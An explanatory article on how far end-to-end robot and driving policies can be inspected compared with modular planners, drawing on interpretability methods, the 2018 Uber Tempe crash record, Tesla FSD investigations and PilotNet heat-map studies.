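# How far end-to-end robot and driving policies can be inspected, compared with modular planners

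## What it means to inspect a policy

In robotics and automated driving, a policy is the rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. A robot arm's policy takes camera images and joint positions and returns motor commands. A car's policy takes camera or laser data and returns steering and braking commands, or a short path for the controller to follow. Engineers build policies in two main ways. A modular planner works in stages, usually perception, planning and control, and each stage passes data to the next in a format that people can read. An end-to-end policy is a single neural network, trained as a whole to map raw observations to low-level actions.

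Both designs are decades old. Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s, ran on a symbolic planner, and in 1988 a small network, ALVINN, generated steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. Cars have mostly used the modular design, but *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes a growing move towards learned planning.

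Inspecting a policy means finding out why it acted as it did. End-to-end policies and modular planners differ most in this respect when something goes wrong. Suppose a gripper closes a little short of a bowl. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) points out that an onlooker cannot tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too early. The two faults need different repairs. With a modular planner, an engineer can read the bowl's estimated position in the log, but an end-to-end policy's log has no such entry.

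### The two designs as formulas

Researchers usually write a policy as π. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a deterministic policy, which returns one action for each situation, from a stochastic policy, which returns a probability for every possible action. A robot seldom has the whole situation in view. It has an observation, which is partial. With o for the observation, l for the instruction in words and a for the low-level action, the end-to-end design is

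a = π(o, l)

and the modular design is

s = f(o), p = g(s, l), a = c(p)

where s is a description of the scene and p is a plan. Substituting each line into the next gives a = c(g(f(o), l)), which is again a function of o and l. So a modular planner is a policy too, and from outside the two are interchangeable. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, rely on exactly this when they run their modular robot system, TiPToP, against π0.5-DROID, an end-to-end robot model, on the same tasks. The difference lies in s and p, two places along the way where a person can stop and read.

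Suppose a robot is told to put a can on a tray. A planner like TiPToP would record the can, the tray, the goal On(can, tray), and the steps pick and place. (TiPToP's perception stage also receives the instruction, because that stage sets the goal. The formulas assign goal-setting to g for simplicity.) The full plan also contains many numbers, such as grasp positions and timed joint angles, but each belongs to a named step with a named object.

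π0.5-DROID is a vision-language-action model, or VLA: an end-to-end robot policy that grew out of a network pretrained on images and text. Given the same instruction, it emits a chunk of 15 actions. Each action holds seven joint velocities and one value that opens or closes the gripper, so a chunk is 15 × 8 = 120 numbers, about one second of movement at the model's 15 steps a second. Then comes another chunk. An engineer knows which joint each number drives. No number carries a label for the can or the tray, or for the stage of the task that the arm has reached.

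### Why a single network is hard to read

The hidden states, the numbers that the network computes between the image and the action, must contain something about the can, or the arm would never reach it. Inspecting them still does not settle much, for several reasons.

The simplest way to train an end-to-end policy is behaviour cloning, in which the network copies recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of ℓ(π(o, l), a*), where a* is the human demonstrator's action and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from it. This expression doesn't include the network's hidden states, so any internal arrangement that produces the same actions gets the same score, whether or not a person could understand it.

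Many different hidden states can produce the same behaviour. For example, a policy might have a hidden state of two numbers, h = (3, 1), where the first is the distance in centimetres from the gripper to the can and the second is 1 because the can is upright. The next layer has weights W = (2, 0) and computes the arm's speed as Wh = 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. If we replace h with Ah, where the matrix A adds the second number to the first, the hidden state becomes (4, 1). If we also replace W with WA⁻¹ = (2, −2), the speed is still 2 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 6. The arm behaves identically in every situation, but the first number is now a distance plus a truth value, a quantity that nobody has a name for. The same is true of any invertible A, because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

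Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, implements the same argument in a few lines of code and measures how far the hidden states can move. In one layer of a small language model, 896 numbers wide, a full rotation produced a total squared difference of about 700,000 between the old hidden states and the new ones, although a matching change to the later weights would leave the output the same. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, made the matching changes as well. In a trained model, they rotated every matrix that touched the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The model's test loss changed by less than the difference between two training runs. Most VLAs are transformers, so this applies to them too. Attention layers have a similar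 freedom inside them. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that a matching change to the next set of weights can cancel any invertible change to one set.

The argument is exact only where linear maps both write and read the hidden state. An activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates special. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer just before its activation function, froze it, and retrained everything after it. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen part of the network had never been trained. Yet networks that started from different random weights did not develop matching neurons.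 Even in the residual stream, where theory predicts no special coordinates, trained transformers develop a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute these to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

The evidence from robots is similarly mixed. Ahmed and colleagues looked for single coordinates that reliably tracked a named fact, such as "the gripper closes next", and found none in OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. In π0.5 and a third model, LingBot-VLA, some raw coordinates did track directions of movement. This is because those models have a separate part that produces the action, and many of its internal directions already follow the action it is about to produce. A single coordinate can therefore have a recognizable meaning, but training does not ensure this.

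Inspection is also difficult because one unit often represents several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it kept more than two by representing them as slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane sit 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negatives to zero leaves only the true feature. This breaks down when two features occur together, which is why rarity matters. Each of the two numbers helps represent most of the five features, so neither can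 be interpreted by itself. A robot policy that must represent every object, pose and phase of a task has far more than five features to encode.

The last difficulty is that small errors feed into later ones, because each action changes the next observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises theory showing that, with discrete actions, the gap between training and deployment grows at most with the square of the running time. With continuous actions, such as joint velocities, the growth can be exponential, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that this can happen even when the physical system is itself stable. For illustration, an error that grows by 5% a step turns one millimetre into thirteen centimetres after 100 steps, or about seven seconds at 15 steps a second.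 (Emitting actions in chunks, as π0.5-DROID does, is one remedy under study.) An engineer who reads the hidden state when the gripper misses may therefore be looking several seconds too late. A modular planner that replans as it goes can also drift, but it logs each step with a timestamp, so an engineer can trace the failure back to the first wrong step.

### What a readable interface guarantees

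In the modular formula a = c(p), the controller receives only the plan, so two scenes that lead to the same plan lead to the same action. Camera data can affect the motors only through p, so a person who has read p has read everything that the action depended on. This guarantee is slightly weaker for real controllers, which also read the joint sensors to stay on the planned path. A concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass, provides the same guarantee inside a neural network.

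The guarantee depends on the interface being strict. Chen and colleagues note that an end-to-end driving system need not be one black box and can produce detected objects or a map alongside its path. In most of the systems they surveyed, however, these outputs have no explicit effect on the final decision. They are side outputs, meaning that the network computes s alongside a but does not have to compute a from s. On a screen, a side output can look identical to an intermediate stage from which the action is computed.

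Even a strict interface does not show why f was wrong. In TiPToP, a large vision-language model names the objects and sets the goal. If it labels the tray a plate, the record will contain the word "plate" but no reason for it. Inspecting f therefore involves all the same difficulties with hidden states, but they are at least confined to one stage, and the engineer knows which.

The interface also doesn't show what information f discarded. By default, TiPToP replaces each object with its convex hull, the smallest shape that encloses it without hollows. This barely changes a can, but it fills in the curve of a banana, so the planner avoids space that is actually empty. The scene description still correctly says "banana", and the loss is visible only to someone who compares the description with the photograph. Chen and colleagues list this kind of information loss among the standing weaknesses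 of modular driving systems, along with errors that pass from one stage to the next.

### Four tools for looking inside

Researchers have to explain a policy after the fact if nobody designed it to be readable. Saulières calls such explanations post-hoc and contrasts them with intrinsic ones, where the policy itself is a readable object such as a set of rules. For post-hoc explanations, researchers mostly use four tools.

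A heat map colours the parts of the input that the action is most sensitive to. In its simplest form, the heat of pixel i is |∂a/∂oᵢ|, which measures how much the action a shifts when that pixel changes slightly. A related version plots attention weights, the numbers by which a transformer mixes information from different image regions. Chen and colleagues say that heat maps carry limited information and are hard to validate, and that the faithfulness of attention maps remains limited. For example, a heat map that highlights a traffic light doesn't show whether the light's colour mattered. The method can also miss the cause of an action. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that has been waiting at a red light. In the training data, braking goes together with both the red light and a speed of zero, so a policy may learn to brake because of the speed. A heat map over the camera image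 would not show this, because the car's speed is not in the image.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a named fact from a hidden state h. For a single fact it computes ŷ = σ(v·h + b), where v holds one weight per hidden number, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The policy stays frozen. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA, which has 33 layers of hidden states with 4,096 numbers each. They recorded five successful runs of each of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, took the true state of the scene from the simulator, and trained probes for facts such as on(bowl, plate) and grasped(bowl). Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) fits the same kind of linear map to the layers of π0.5.

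The high scores deserve some suspicion, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the facts were easy to guess. Apart from two bowls, every object sat in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination was always the plate. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to appear in earlier layers and action facts in later ones, but they saw no such pattern and suspect that the easy data hid it.

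**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe finds only what someone thought to ask for. A sparse autoencoder works without labels and tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + b′

Training adjusts E, D and the two constants b and b′ to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ). The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Each column of D is a direction in the hidden state. Its length is fixed at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D. The aim is for each direction to track one thing. Ahmed and colleagues gave their autoencoders four times as many features as the layer had numbers, named each feature with a fixed rule, and kept a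 name only if it was right at least 90% of the time on runs not used to choose it. In OpenVLA, many features qualified for a name, although no raw coordinate had. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies the method to an end-to-end driving model because single neurons there also mix unrelated features.

It is less clear how far the features reflect the policy rather than the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with different random starts and found that only 30% of the features matched. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the hidden state, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. The OpenVLA figure is higher, at 81 to 83%, but it covers only features that had already been named.

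**Interventions.** The tools described so far only observe the policy. An intervention changes the policy's input or internal activations and checks whether the action changes too. An input test compares π(o, l) with π(o, l′), for example by replacing "can" with "banana" in the instruction, keeping the scene the same, and checking whether the arm goes somewhere else. An internal test replaces the activation h with h + αu, a push of size α along a chosen direction u, and lets the rest of the network run. If the policy is stochastic, the action can differ between runs even without an intervention, so the comparison needs many runs with and without the change.

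### Present and used

Only an intervention can distinguish information that a network uses from information that is merely present in it. In the two-number example, h = (3, 1), the second number records whether the can is upright, and a probe would read it perfectly. But the weights were (2, 0), so changing the 1 to 0 leaves the speed at 6. High probe accuracy, like that of Lu and colleagues, is therefore evidence only that the information is present. They did not test whether the network uses it.

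Interventions can also mislead. In the rewritten network, with hidden state (4, 1) and weights (2, −2), setting the second number to 0 raises the speed to 8. This edit also changes the distance to the can that the state represents, because (4, 0) stands for a distance of 4 in those coordinates. The higher speed could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the policy's output depends on whether the can is upright. An intervention's reliability depends on the direction along which it changes the state, which is a large part of why it helps to find good directions first.

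Ahmed and colleagues ran the test on robot policies in simulation by holding one named feature at a high value while the arm moved. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while random directions barely changed it. In π0.5, holding the feature named for movement along +x at a high value cut the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, whereas random features gave 0.48. The action depended on the feature, but with the opposite sign from the one its name suggested, so someone relying on the name would have pushed the arm backwards. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions, since ordinary probes also point the wrong way.

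An explanation of a policy's action is faithful if it identifies what determined the action. For example, "It braked because the light was red" is faithful if the car would not have braked had the light been green and everything else the same. If the policy braked because of the speedometer reading instead, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the light was red and braking for it was sensible.

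### Three questions for any system

A person judging how open a policy is to inspection can therefore ask what they can read from it, whether the action depends on what they read, and what is given up to make the policy readable. The formulas in a strict modular planner show in advance whether the action depends on what is read, but for any other policy finding out takes an experiment.

Making a policy inspectable has several drawbacks. A readable interface can discard something the task needs, such as the curve of the banana. When the stages are separate, Chen and colleagues observe, engineers tune a detector for detection scores and a planner for safe and comfortable driving, and a better detector does not always lead to better driving. Tools applied to an already trained policy do not affect its performance, but training a probe requires labelled data, and so does naming a sparse autoencoder's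 features by a fixed rule, as Ahmed and colleagues did. Lu and colleagues used a simulator that labelled up to 236 statements about the scene as true or false at every step. In a kitchen, someone has to get those labels from other sensors or by hand.

Measuring how much performance a policy loses by being readable also needs care. An open-loop test compares the policy's actions with a recording of what an expert did. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it encounters next. Small errors barely affect the open-loop score, because the recorded car stays in the middle of the lane whatever the policy outputs. A readable policy can therefore match an opaque one on recordings and still drive worse.

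## The 2018 Uber crash and what a modular car's records showed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system was a modular planner that logged its intermediate states, so investigators could follow what it had computed about the woman in the seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published their account in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

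### From detection to braking

The car detected objects mainly with a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It usually assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane, while an object classed as "other" got no goal and was treated as stationary. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already found it) to predict its path. If that path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or course.

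The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could trigger extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

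### The last six seconds

The table follows the NTSB timeline, which investigators built from the car's log. Every row down to 0.2 seconds describes the same woman.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Logged class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | Detected her and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Static | Treated her as a new object |
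| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Had no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Used her history and a vehicle's goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between static and along the left lane | At 3.6, planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Had no tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Used her history and a bicycle's goal |
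| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Could no longer steer round her; began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Ended the delay, sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

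The log shows that the car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next junction, though a bystander might have thought it was reacting too late to the woman. The planner had made that plan while it still predicted that she would stay out of the way. Only the last fifth of a second is in doubt, because a communication delay left it unclear whether the car began slowing for her before the operator took over.

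### Separate faults

The software needed at least two positions to calculate the woman's velocity, but it discarded her earlier positions whenever her class changed. In most cases it then predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software still mispredicted her path because of the goal it assumed for that class. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow lanes, so it predicted that she would travel up the left lane when she was walking across it. The NTSB attributes the failure to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

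The log can also be used to estimate roughly how much each fault mattered. At 44 mph and within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 110 metres from the point of impact when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and 41 metres away a little over two seconds before the crash. If the software had predicted her path correctly at any time before then, the car could have stopped without emergency braking.

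Uber's caps on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her. The caps let braking build up only gradually, so even if it had started at once, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which is enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to act, so full braking might not have saved her, but any impact would have been far slower.

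Because these were separate parts of the design, Uber could change them separately. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also changed the emergency rule so that the car would brake as hard as the caps allow, even when that could only make a collision less severe.

Investigators could not identify the faults from the log alone. It repeatedly showed "static" after a change of class, but they also needed to know the rule in Uber's design that discarded the history. They found the car's recorded motion consistent with Volvo's own data modules. They had no second source for the object classes and predicted paths, because Volvo's collision-avoidance systems, which might have recorded their own detections, were off. The timeline also doesn't explain why the lidar data looked like a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at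 the next.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not any of these faults. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The planner's log contains very little about either. Most of the evidence on the operator came from a camera facing into the car. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up again only about one second before impact. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status, but the tablet's records showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed she had been streaming a television programme.

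Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It could review footage of its operators but rarely did. It had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. A complete record of the planner's intermediate states would not have explained any of Uber's decisions about staffing, review and braking. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, so a readable design did not by itself lead Uber to fix the faults in time.

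### What investigators ask of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. Since version 12, it has been largely an end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, contrasts this design with rivals' separate stages for perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been pursuing two defect cases that cover FSD. Both include older versions, so a crash in either case may not have involved an end-to-end network.

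NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a case covering 58 incidents. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Some of the cars appear to have stopped fully first. Nobody can tell from outside whether such a car registered the light as green or registered it as red and went anyway.

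In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for data that could settle this. It requested a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that shows how the software perceived and classified the traffic signals, whether it was right, whether its reading conflicted with the map, and what movement it planned. Such a timeline would be close to the Tempe table. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what the car indicates to the driver and what it plans to do, which are possible when a display is only a side output.

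Public documents give little idea of what Tesla supplied. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla until 9 March 2026 to convert the cars' internal message logs, crash-recorder data and video into readable files. Tesla asked for six more weeks for other material because of the volume of data, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April. A company with a modular car could have the same problems with file formats and data volume, so they are not evidence that the network is impossible to inspect. Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla acted to address the problem, but NHTSA does not give their cause.

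The other case, on poor visibility, has produced some findings. FSD relies on cameras, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Investigators could therefore draw conclusions about perception from the material they had. The two-page summary does not explain why the software missed those vehicles or attribute any gap to the network's design, but it is an interim document about a whole fleet, while the Tempe report is the final account of a single crash. The summary does mention "internal data and labeling limitations" at Tesla, which may have led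 to undercounting of crashes.

The regulator had to rely on Tesla's estimate that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine incidents. Anyone can make a similar estimate for the Tempe case from the published speeds and braking limits, but the published summary of the Tesla case has no comparable data.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much more, including message logs, annotated video and drawings of the path that the software planned in each crash. For two versions of the component that judges whether the cameras can see well enough, Tesla must state how many training examples show fog, glare or dust, how often the component was right and wrong, and what confidence threshold it used. It must also supply ten random examples of each condition that triggers the component. These requests suit a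 learned component because a classifier that misses glare may have no single faulty rule that an engineer can point to, like Uber's rule about tracking history. The cause may lie in its training data or its threshold. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 23 September to answer one of the questions.

Some questions about a crash can be answered without looking inside the network. A record of the accelerator pedal, for example, can establish who was controlling the speed, whatever the design of the software. In June 2026 a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman. The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. But the car's data indicate that the driver had overridden it, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision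 with Residence* (2026). The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car exceeded 70 mph, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point to redactions in the federal records of those crashes. In an earlier case, Tesla asked the regulator to withhold marked parts of its answers (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). A perfectly readable planner would be just as closed to the public if its maker kept the logs confidential.

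### Testing behaviour instead of mechanisms

European regulators have taken another approach to automated driving systems, which they must approve before manufacturers can sell them. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses EU Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first framework for approving such systems. The regulation limits each system to the conditions it was built for, such as particular roads or weather. Within those limits, tests put the whole vehicle through traffic scenarios and judge its behaviour without examining how each component works. Assessment continues with road tests and, after sale, monitoring.

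A test scenario modelled on Tempe would have someone push a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The car would pass the test if it avoided the person, whether it classified them as a pedestrian, a bicycle or nothing. Uber's car would probably have failed. Testers can compare a modular planner and an end-to-end policy fairly by running both through the same scenario. But somebody has to think of the scenario beforehand, and Uber's designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A failed test also wouldn't show whether the engineers should fix the object classes, the tracking history or the braking rule.

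Eriksson objects that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how these systems will behave. Eriksson builds on three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: corporate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine learning. Eriksson adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open, physical environment. A laboratory cannot reproduce all of these interactions, so the regulation moves part of the testing onto public roads and continues it after sale. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects of an indefinite experiment, while regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

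The objection also applies to readable cars, since the Uber test car that killed someone on a public road used a modular planner. But to learn from what happens after sale, regulators need to find out why a car failed, and scenario results alone cannot show them. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, the European Transport Safety Council makes a related call for an EU agency to collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings.

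## Networks that steer from camera images

Unlike the Uber car, an end-to-end driving network leaves no log of object classes and predicted paths. Researchers have looked for substitutes since 2016, when the chipmaker NVIDIA used a network to steer a car on public roads from camera images. They began with heat maps and have recently turned to sparse autoencoders.

### PilotNet and its heat maps

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained the network that NVIDIA later named PilotNet. It takes the image from one forward-facing camera and returns a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The command is 0 for driving straight and negative for left turns. PilotNet was tiny by today's standards, with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. One layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers scan it for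 patterns, and three fully connected layers turn the result into the command. The team meant the last three to act as the steering controller, but noted that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between perception and control.

The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey. A network trained only on good driving cannot recover from its own mistakes, so the team added images that showed the car off-centre or at an angle. Some came from two extra cameras and the rest from digitally shifting and rotating the recordings. The team paired each image with steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

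Bojarski and colleagues trained the network without labels for lanes, kerbs or other cars, and saw this as an advantage. They argued that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because people can interpret them, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), Bojarski, Chen and colleagues went further and wrote that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". By then, the best version of their network averaged about 500 km on highways between human takeovers.

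To find out what the network relied on, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) developed a method for making heat maps that could run on the car's computer, described in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids that record where in the image a pattern occurred. The method averages the maps in each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. A pixel is bright only if every layer was active there. The bright regions included lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On one road without markings they included parked cars, and on another they included the grass at the roadside.

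The heat map calculation does not use the steering command. Replacing the three layers that compute the command with random ones would leave the map unchanged. By itself, the map shows where the convolutional layers respond strongly. Connecting those responses to the steering required a separate test.

Bojarski and colleagues selected the bright pixels, widened the selection by 30 pixels, and shifted it sideways without moving the rest of the image. Across 200 images, the median steering command changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

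This intervention is good evidence that PilotNet's steering depended mainly on the highlighted regions, but it doesn't identify which object in a region mattered, or which of the object's features. With a 30-pixel margin, a selection drawn around a lane line also includes whatever is next to the line. Such details had already caused a problem for NVIDIA at a Las Vegas trade show in 2017. The team had trained PilotNet on recordings from the demonstration course. Shortly before the opening, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car no longer stayed in its lanes, apparently because the network had come to depend on objects that a human driver would ignore. Retraining with the new surroundings and different lighting fixed the problem.

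### What a heat map can establish

Game-playing networks allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can change the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first surveyed how researchers used heat maps of such networks, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

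Many heat-map methods already make a small intervention by blurring or masking a patch of the image and measuring how much the output changes. But a game could never display a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may not reflect normal play. Atrey and colleagues used versions of two Atari games whose internal state they could edit, so every altered image was one the game could produce.

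In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through it. Heat maps of a trained network were bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the network had learned to aim there. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the wall moves, but it did not do so reliably. The patch faded when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. These results describe only the heat map, and finding out whether the network aims at the relocated tunnel would require measuring where it sends the ball.

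The other game, Amidar, is a maze with enemies. The heat map was bright on the displayed score, and Atrey and colleagues altered that number in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random values. The network played worse, by different amounts, so it did use the score. Yet the brightness hardly changed, and its correlation with the loss of reward never exceeded 0.27. The map correctly highlighted the score but gave almost no information about how it affected play. The researchers also thought enemies looked brighter when they were close to the player, but found no such relationship when they measured it.

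Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which an experiment must then test. They studied one type of network on two games, so their results don't show how often heat maps mislead. Work on image classifiers also suggests that heat maps can mislead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark that deletes the pixels a heat map ranks highest and retrains the classifier without them. Several heat-map methods did about as well as random rankings. However, filling the deleted pixels with a fixed value can distort the results of deletion tests.

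According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still usually make heat maps for one trained game-playing network in a few situations and interpret them by eye. In driving, *TuringPAI* (2026) compares heat maps from two versions of a current model in the same way. It notes some heat around a pedestrian or cyclist in one version, and says only that this "may indicate" an additional cue.

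In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) tried to get better heat maps by adding a training term that rewards feature maps for responding to different parts of the image. In the CARLA driving simulator, the highlighted area then covered 27–33% of the pixels belonging to pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 6–9%. The average driving score in closed-loop tests also rose from 53 to 62 out of 100.

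It is less clear that the heat maps became more informative. In both networks, only 1 to 2% of the highlighted pixels lay on those objects, which suggests that the highlighted area mostly just grew. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the amount of heat with the steering. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.19 for the new network's two steering outputs, so heat accounts for at most 3.5% of the variation in steering. They take the positive sign as evidence of better focus, but the original network had a stronger correlation, −0.22, on one output.

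### Causal confusion

A driving network can closely match human drivers on recordings while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn from the same drives. One network's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's input is the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

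This mistake produces few errors on the recordings. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, so 30 of every 600 images are taken during braking. The light comes on one image after the braking starts and goes off one image after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong on only two of the 600 images, an error of 0.3%, but a car that follows the rule by itself never starts to brake.

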